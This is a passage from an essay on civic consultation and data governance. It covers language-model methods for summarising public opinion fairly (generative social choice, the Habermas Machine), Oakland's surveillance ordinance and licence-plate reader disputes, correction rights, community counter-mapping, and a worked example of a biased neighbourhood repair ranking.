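The method builds the list one statement at a time. The model looks for a statement that a group of *n*/*k* people would all rate as highly as possible, using the lowest rating in the group as the statement's score. It predicts everyone's rating, sets aside the *n*/*k* people who like the statement most, and repeats with the rest. Fish and colleagues proved that the method meets the guarantee if the model writes statements and predicts ratings perfectly. In their tests, its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points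 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The researchers tested the method on abortion policy. One hundred Americans described their views, the software produced five statements, and another 100 people rated them. The researchers matched 20 people to each statement, and 84 of the 100 felt that theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o read all the responses and wrote five statements itself, the figure was 78. The difference is small, and the matching inflated both figures because the researchers chose the assignment that gave the highest average rating.

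The researchers also searched each list for neglected groups, using the other list's statements as alternatives. The largest such group had five people for their method and nine for the simple prompt, both well short of the 20 needed to break the guarantee. When the main positions on a subject are well known, a good model may need little help to represent them.

In a follow-up, also called *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) proved a weaker guarantee that holds even when predictions are imperfect, and limited the list by its total length instead of the number of statements. They tested their method on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments from 41 people in a Polis conversation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. For Bowling Green, 5% of the alternative statements they tried revealed a group with a fair complaint about their list, compared with 13% for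 a list that GPT-4o wrote directly. For the drug reviews, the figures were 10 to 19% for their lists and 36 to 65% for GPT-4o's. These differences are larger than in the abortion study, but GPT-4o did the rating as well as the writing, so the tests don't show whether the reviewers themselves would have felt better represented.

Boehmer and colleagues' rule also divides the words in proportion to support, so if nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, the nine get nine tenths of the list. That suits a disagreement over the flood levy, but it would still leave out the farm track.

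Hafid and colleagues compared several rules for selecting a list of opinions, using real discussions among Americans about protest, with 105 to 307 participants per question. They counted people as unrepresented if they approved of none of the selected opinions. On divisive questions, when the list was very short, rules based on proportional guarantees left fewer people unrepresented than picking opinions with support across political groups. Picking the most popular opinions did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes did worse. The pattern also held in data from a virtual citizens' assembly in Britain.

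No rule did best on every measure. A proportional rule can leave out an unusual opinion with few supporters, so officials who use one still need to read the opinions it covers worst. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a further check. Participants vote on each other's statements alongside the model's list, and officials adopt the list only if the votes show that every group large enough to deserve a statement got one.

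### Criticising the draft

Participants can also say what a draft has missed. The best-known test of this is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that people reasoning together under fair conditions can reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in Britain.

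Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The software ran an election on the predicted rankings and showed the group a few winners, which the participants ranked themselves. The participants wrote criticisms of the top statement, the software produced revised versions, and the participants voted again. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

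In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator, with some training and a bonus for winning. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. These contests had no criticism stage, and the mediators were not professionals. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no more likely to include the minority's view.

Criticism made more difference. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put in more work, so the researchers gave other groups revisions from a version of the machine that did not receive the criticisms. Participants ranked the revisions that used the criticisms higher.

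The researchers used software to place every text on a scale from agreeing to disagreeing with the proposal, so they could see how minorities fared. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, equal to their share. Their weight rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. However, participants' own views drifted towards the majority. Among rounds that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29 to 32% and the minority grew in 20 to 26%.

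The weight of 0.36 measures where a statement falls between yes and no. A revision could therefore move towards people who oppose a flood wall without mentioning their reason, for example that the wall would send water down the farm track. A council that wants to keep such reasons would have to list each criticism and record whether the revision dealt with it.

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) question how much the experiments prove, because the machine's voting rule favours majorities and minorities had influence only on average. For example, if the model drafted 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insulted a minority, the rule would select the insult if a slim majority preferred it.

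One proposal is a proportional veto. A group with 30% of the participants could block a statement if its members all preferred more than 70% of the possible alternatives to it. In a test on preferences that ChatGPT had invented for imaginary people, the machine's voting rule sometimes chose statements that a sizeable group would have blocked. The result shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it would among real people.

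*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) raises a different objection, that the experiments cannot show whether people reasoned their way to agreement or the model found wording that nobody minded. The control groups answer part of this, since participants who only read each other's opinions did not move closer together, while agreement rose by about eight percentage points in groups that used the machine. But persuasive wording could produce that rise as well as good reasoning could. A later test with small models, reported in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), found no clear improvement from drafting up to 50 candidate statements instead of one, so more computing may not help.

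Two years after the experiments, Tessler and colleagues warned that the same method might produce short, bland statements for a large group, and that it would be hard to check whether a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions reflected anything people had written. So for a consultation, the criticism stage is more promising than the search for a single statement. A council could send the draft list of themes to everyone who responded and ask what is missing. This would take a few more weeks, and the people who reply a second time will tend to be those with time and confidence. But one reply from somebody in the valley would be enough to tell the council that the list leaves out the track.

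### Where the choices conflict

Several of these safeguards make people easier to identify. If a council publishes needs by village, age and disability, a line about "a wheelchair user over 80" may describe one person whom every neighbour recognises, and a link to the original letter reveals everything else in it. Officials often avoid this by withholding figures for small groups. A minimum group size of twenty would again hide the eleven cottages with old boilers, though a minimum of ten would not. The council could instead publish only a reworded version of each need and let the staff who check the summary open the letters. Outsiders would then have to trust that the letters support the published needs.

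The choice of aggregation rule also affects privacy. Hafid and colleagues' rule for finding support across political groups requires each participant's political leaning. Polis and the proportional rules need less personal information because they can work from votes alone, but if everyone they fail to represent is deaf, for example, that pattern may go undetected.

Organised campaigns can exploit rules that protect small groups. Suppose a consultation will produce five statements, and a group needs a fifth of the responses to claim one. With 1,000 responses, a group of 200 qualifies. If a campaign then sends in 250 letters with the same demand, the threshold rises to 250, so the campaign can claim a statement and the real group of 200 loses its claim. In Polis, a small bloc that votes together may become a group of its own, and its disagreement then lowers the score of anything it opposes.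 As with the payment formulas in Kenya, a designer may have to accept a slightly less accurate rule to reward manipulation less.

Officials can avoid part of the conflict by treating rare facts and rare preferences differently. Before adding the campaign's demand to the list, they have to know how many of the 250 letters came from real people. They don't need that count for the farm track, because even if only one letter describes the flooding, an engineer can check it when it rains. A campaign that invents a flood therefore gains nothing by sending the letter 250 times.

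## Which rights and institutions keep the picture open to correction?

Better software can show a council that residents object to a flood wall, or to being scored at all, but the council can still go ahead. In Oakland, California, city departments need the elected city council's permission before they buy or use surveillance technology.

### Permission before purchase

In 2013 Oakland was quietly planning a surveillance centre that would combine licence-plate readers, gunshot detectors, facial recognition software and more than 700 cameras, some of them in schools and public housing. The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021) reports that protests made the council limit the project to the port and airport. In 2016 the council set up a Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers, and in 2018 it passed an ordinance on surveillance technology.

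Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) sets out how the city approves a surveillance tool. A department first writes a public report on what the tool does, what it costs, how it might affect civil liberties and which alternatives the department considered. It also drafts a policy on who may use the data and how long the city will keep them. The Privacy Advisory Commission has 90 days to recommend that the council adopt, change or reject the policy. The council then votes in public, and may approve the tool only if it decides that the benefits outweigh the costs, that civil liberties are safe, and that no cheaper or less harmful option would work as well. Every year the department reports on how it used the tool, and the council decides again. Anyone can sue over a breach of the ordinance.

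Pandey and Saxena rate Oakland's arrangement above what they found in Allegheny and Detroit, because Oakland's council cannot lawfully act until it has considered the commission's advice. They also repeat a warning from the law's organisers that its emergency exception invites evasion. To use the exception, police must believe in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury, or that evidence about a death or serious injury is about to be destroyed. They must also report to the commission afterwards and normally return the equipment within seven days. But police themselves make the first judgement about whether the exception applies, and a similar exception covers some very large events.

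At the commission's second meeting, in 2016, the police explained in public for the first time how they used devices that imitate phone masts to locate people's phones. They had been using the devices since 2006. The council then adopted a policy, drafted by the commission, that required warrants and yearly reports.

Outright refusals of surveillance proposals are rare. *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), a fact sheet by the campaign group Secure Justice, lists one permanently rejected proposal across seven California jurisdictions with surveillance ordinances, and no order to stop using existing equipment. More often, comments from the public and outside experts led to changes in the rules for using a tool. The group was urging Portland to pass a similar law, so it had a reason to make the process look painless. Departments may also have dropped weak proposals before anyone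 could reject them.

Oakland's licence-plate readers show how the process can fail. Brian Hofer, who chaired the commission and runs Secure Justice, asked the police for records in 2019. They told him to file a public records request, like any other citizen, and never handed over everything. The records they produced in 2021 showed that the FBI had unrestricted access to the scans. The police also admitted keeping scans for two years, although their own policy allowed six months, and doing no audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018. The commission had recommended suspending the readers for two years, but a council committee only told the police to supply the documents.

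Hofer sued the city as a private citizen in September 2021, and the city settled in 2024. Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025) reports a second lawsuit, which alleges that the police broke the settlement's rules from the day they took effect. It cites logs of millions of searches by outside agencies.

Oakland's chief privacy officer blamed misunderstandings for the earlier dispute and thought everyone was doing their best. Even if he was right, the commissioners could not judge a tool without the records, and they had no lawyer or staff of their own to find them. Seattle, by contrast, had three full-time employees working on its surveillance ordinance. Hofer concluded that the model could not work without an inspector general who can see the raw data.

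In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against a contract with Flock Safety for 290 license plate readers and 40 steerable cameras. The council approved it 7–1 in December but added five independent audits, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. By August 2026 the city had still not signed the contract, but the existing readers were running. In the Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), a local reporter guesses that an agreement with the state highway patrol covers them.

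Residents know that the police recorded about 638 million plates in 2025 because the ordinance requires yearly reports. But a report is useful only if somebody examines it. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026) includes minutes of a meeting that June, when five commissioners attended, the minimum for a vote. They discussed the plate-reader report and endorsed it unanimously, then passed four of the other five annual reports with no recorded discussion. The next item on the July agenda was an allegation that two regional intelligence networks had gained unauthorised access to the plate data.

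### Rights for the person recorded

An ordinance like Oakland's lets a city decide whether to use a tool, but a person whose record is wrong needs to find out that the record exists, see it, have it corrected, and reach someone who can overrule a decision based on it. In San Francisco, seven officers pulled Denise Green from her car at gunpoint because a plate reader had misread her number plate by one digit and nobody had taken the few seconds needed to compare the plate with the alert. The Secure Justice fact sheet reports that the city paid her $495,000.

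The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has given people most of these rights since 2018. They can ask what an organisation holds about them, get a copy and have mistakes corrected. If a computer alone makes a decision with serious effects, they can ask a human to review it, with some exceptions. Organisations could try to escape this duty by having an employee approve the computer's answer. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score can count as the decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In a 2025 case, a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the score had used their data, and that a formula alone was not enough.

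The United States has no general law of this kind, but its constitution requires a fair process before a state takes away a benefit. The West Virginia woman who lost much of her care budget won her case under this requirement. As Katyal recounts, the court found that the contractor had given no "ascertainable standards" and no reasons specific to her. She did not have to prove that the algorithm was wrong, which would have been almost impossible while its factors were secret.

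People who object to being recorded at all have had less success. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled for Norfolk, Virginia, in a lawsuit over its more than 170 licence-plate readers, and the residents who had sued said they would appeal, according to Institute for Justice's *Hampton Roads Residents Will Appeal Court Decision* (2026). In July a Californian appeal court rejected a claim against a plate-reader company, according to California Courts Newsroom's *San Diego appeals court finds license plate data collection alone not harm* (2026).

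In Everett, Washington, a man requested every image that the city's license plate readers had taken in a 30-minute window. The city refused because no investigator had looked at the images, but a judge ruled in February 2026 that they were public records. HeraldNet reports that the city paused its cameras over privacy and later agreed to a $25,000 settlement. Public records laws of this kind let anyone request images of any driver. The European right of access is safer for other drivers because it covers only the requester's own data.

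Britain's disability benefits give better evidence of how often ordinary people use their rights than a few lawsuits do. Claimants who disagree with a decision on Personal Independence Payment can ask the department to reconsider, then go to an independent tribunal that can replace the decision with its own. In recent years, claimants have won well over half of the hearings, but they have taken fewer than one in ten decisions that far. The people who persist probably have stronger cases, so most of the other decisions may be sound. But a process that ill or disabled people have to pursue for months must also cause some who would have won to give up.

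Winning an appeal does not always change the rule behind the mistake. From 2017, members of Australia's appeals tribunal ruled that Robodebt's income averaging could not prove a debt. The welfare agency did not contest those rulings, but it kept sending demands to other people until 2019. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients could not easily cite them. If agencies had to publish how many of their decisions a tribunal overturned and why, they would find it harder to treat a faulty rule as a series of isolated errors.

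### When communities make the record

Correction rights also don't let people change the categories a record uses. A villager can have her name corrected on a land register, but the register will still have no column for a shared mango tree. Some communities have made their own records instead.

In 1995 Nancy Peluso, who studies forest policy, described two sets of maps of Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. Government foresters had zoned the land for uses such as logging and conservation, with little regard for the claims of the Dayak people who lived there. Villagers and activists responded by mapping those claims, combining local sketches with satellite positioning to make maps in the style officials used. Peluso called this counter-mapping. Communities have used such maps to oppose logging concessions and oil palm plantations. Conservationists used them to argue that a strict nature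 reserve, Kayan Mentarang, should become a national park where people could keep using the forest.

One objection is that these maps do to custom what the surveyor did to parcel 14. Two villages may have hunted on the same hill for generations without deciding whose it was, and a line on a map forces them to decide. The map can also preserve one year's arrangement, or the version told by the men who attended the meeting. Peluso saw that mapping could freeze customs that had kept changing, but thought villagers had almost no choice but to map their land, because officials would overlook unmapped claims.

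A map of how people use land does less of this damage than a map of borders. In the 1970s, Inuit hunters, trappers and berry-pickers in northern Canada marked the places they had used during their lives. Their areas could overlap, and nobody had to say where one family's land stopped. The maps supported the land claim that led to the creation of Nunavut, although the settlement of that claim eventually set boundaries.

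A community's map also needs legal force. Indonesia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2013 that customary forests are not state forests. But communities must first win official recognition, and a decade after the ruling, officials had recognized only a small part of the land that communities had mapped.

The CARE principles apply the same idea to data of every kind. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, published them in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Scientists already had the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, but these do not cover who should decide how data is reused or who should benefit.

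Mayi Kuwayu, a long-term study of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults in Australia, works this way. It began in 2018, a year before the principles appeared, but Raymond Lovett, who leads it, helped write them. The questionnaire asks about ties to ancestral land, language and kinship, which health surveys had mostly left out. A committee of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people decides which researchers may use the answers. This gives participants' communities a say in the categories and the uses. But it adds a step before an urgent health study can begin, and the committee's members may not speak for everyone they represent.

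### Limits on use

Governments can also limit what they do with accurate records, for example by keeping separate registers for separate purposes. In 1983 Germany's Constitutional Court allowed a census but stopped town halls from using people's answers to correct their registers of residents. It reasoned that people would answer honestly only if their answers stayed with the statisticians. The drawback became clear in 2011, when a census counted about 1.5 million fewer residents than the official figures, and statisticians still could not tell the town halls which entries were wrong. In the boiler example, the same rule would stop the benefits office from reading the widower's letter about his nephew, but it would also shelter people who were committing fraud.

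Rules on why police may search data need someone to check the searches. Sturm (2026), in *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’*, reports that San Francisco tightened its limits on license plate data in October 2026 after similar laws had failed to prevent questionable searches. An audit made more difference in Mountain View, California, where it found that federal agencies could access the city's camera data without the police knowing. Officials voted to end the contract, according to Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025).

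An expiry date on a surveillance contract makes a council decide again whether to keep it. In July 2026 Cleveland's council voted 9–6 to extend its contract for license plate readers by only six months, and added privacy protections. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, quotes a councillor who supported the extension: "We cannot have the license plate readers go dark." Once police rely on a tool, letting it expire looks dangerous, so renewal can become automatic. Deleting old data can also hinder investigations, since detectives sometimes need to know where a car was months before anyone reported a crime.

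Small trials limit the damage from a bad design but delay a good one. Public review can also be slow. In San Diego, whose council passed a similar law in 2022, the first technology to complete the process took eight months, according to The San Diego Union-Tribune (2024). The council loosened the law in 2024, and in December 2025 it approved all 54 of the police department's surveillance technologies by 5 votes to 3, as Tamrat reported. One evening is too short to weigh 54 tools properly, even with nearly six hours of testimony and debate.

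The last option is not to collect some data, but this can hide a need or an injustice. Oakland's ordinance requires annual reports to give the race of each person subjected to a technology, but the commission can waive this if collecting the information would be too burdensome or invasive. In June 2026 it recommended continuing a waiver for the police crime laboratory. Without this data, it is harder to tell whether a technology mainly affects one group. Data about places can partly make up for this. The Secure Justice fact sheet cites an analysis that found Oakland's police used plate readers disproportionately in historically Black and Latino neighbourhoods, even after allowing for car and property crime.

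### A city ranks its neighbourhoods

Suppose a city has a language model sort every repair request by type. The city then ranks neighbourhoods by requests per 1,000 residents, and those at the top get money first. Hillside has 5,000 residents and 300 requests, so it scores 60. Dockside has 4,000 residents and 160 requests, so it scores 40 and has to wait.

Many people in Dockside rent from landlords who dislike complaints. If residents there report a quarter of their problems and residents of Hillside report three quarters, the true figures are 160 problems per 1,000 people in Dockside (40 / 0.25) and 80 in Hillside (60 / 0.75). Dockside then has twice Hillside's need but a lower score. Giving people the right to correct their own records would not change the ranking, because all 460 requests could be accurate and the tenants who kept quiet have no record to correct.

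| Error | Rule most likely to catch it | How the rule could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The city has marked a leak as fixed when it is not | Tenants can see and correct the entry | They do not know that the entry affects the ranking |
| The model files "the lift is broken and I can't get to dialysis" under routine maintenance | The city tells the sender how it sorted her request, and a named official can change it | She is too ill to reply |
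| Dockside's tenants do not complain | Residents carry out their own door-to-door survey, and the city must answer it | Confident residents speak for the rest |
| Requests are a poor proxy for need | A commission reviews the formula before a council vote | Volunteers have no staff to test it |
| Police use the ranking to choose streets to patrol | A limit on purpose, with an independent check of the search logs | Nobody reads the logs |
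| An old ranking steers money after conditions have changed | The ranking expires after a year | The council renews it because the budget depends on it |
| Residents do not want the city to rank them | The council can refuse the system | A majority elsewhere outvotes them |

An ordinance like Oakland's may not cover the ranking. Its definition of surveillance technology includes software that analyses information capable of being associated with "any individual or group", which seems broad enough. But it exempts city databases that contain nothing gathered by surveillance technology, and a file of repair requests may well be exempt. The ordinance would forbid adding a forecast of where crime was likely, which counts as predictive policing, but would allow a map of past crimes. San Diego no longer requires public review of databases, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech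 approved* (2026).

Officials may also fail to recognise that the tools they use are algorithmic. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Dailey and colleagues, 2019) reports that Seattle staff who applied the city's surveillance ordinance considered none of the technologies listed under it to be algorithmic, although several used machine learning. The staff had concentrated on what the tools collected. A law meant to cover algorithmic ranking should therefore apply to any system that scores people or places to allocate money, whatever data it uses.

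The city could continue urgent repairs during the review, fixing burst pipes as people report them. For one year, it could use the ranking to allocate a tenth of the planned repair budget. Inspectors would visit a random sample of homes in every neighbourhood, including homes that had sent no requests. They would probably find Dockside's unreported leaks within weeks. The city would have to keep the inspectors on after the trial, because the reporting gap could open somewhere else the following year.
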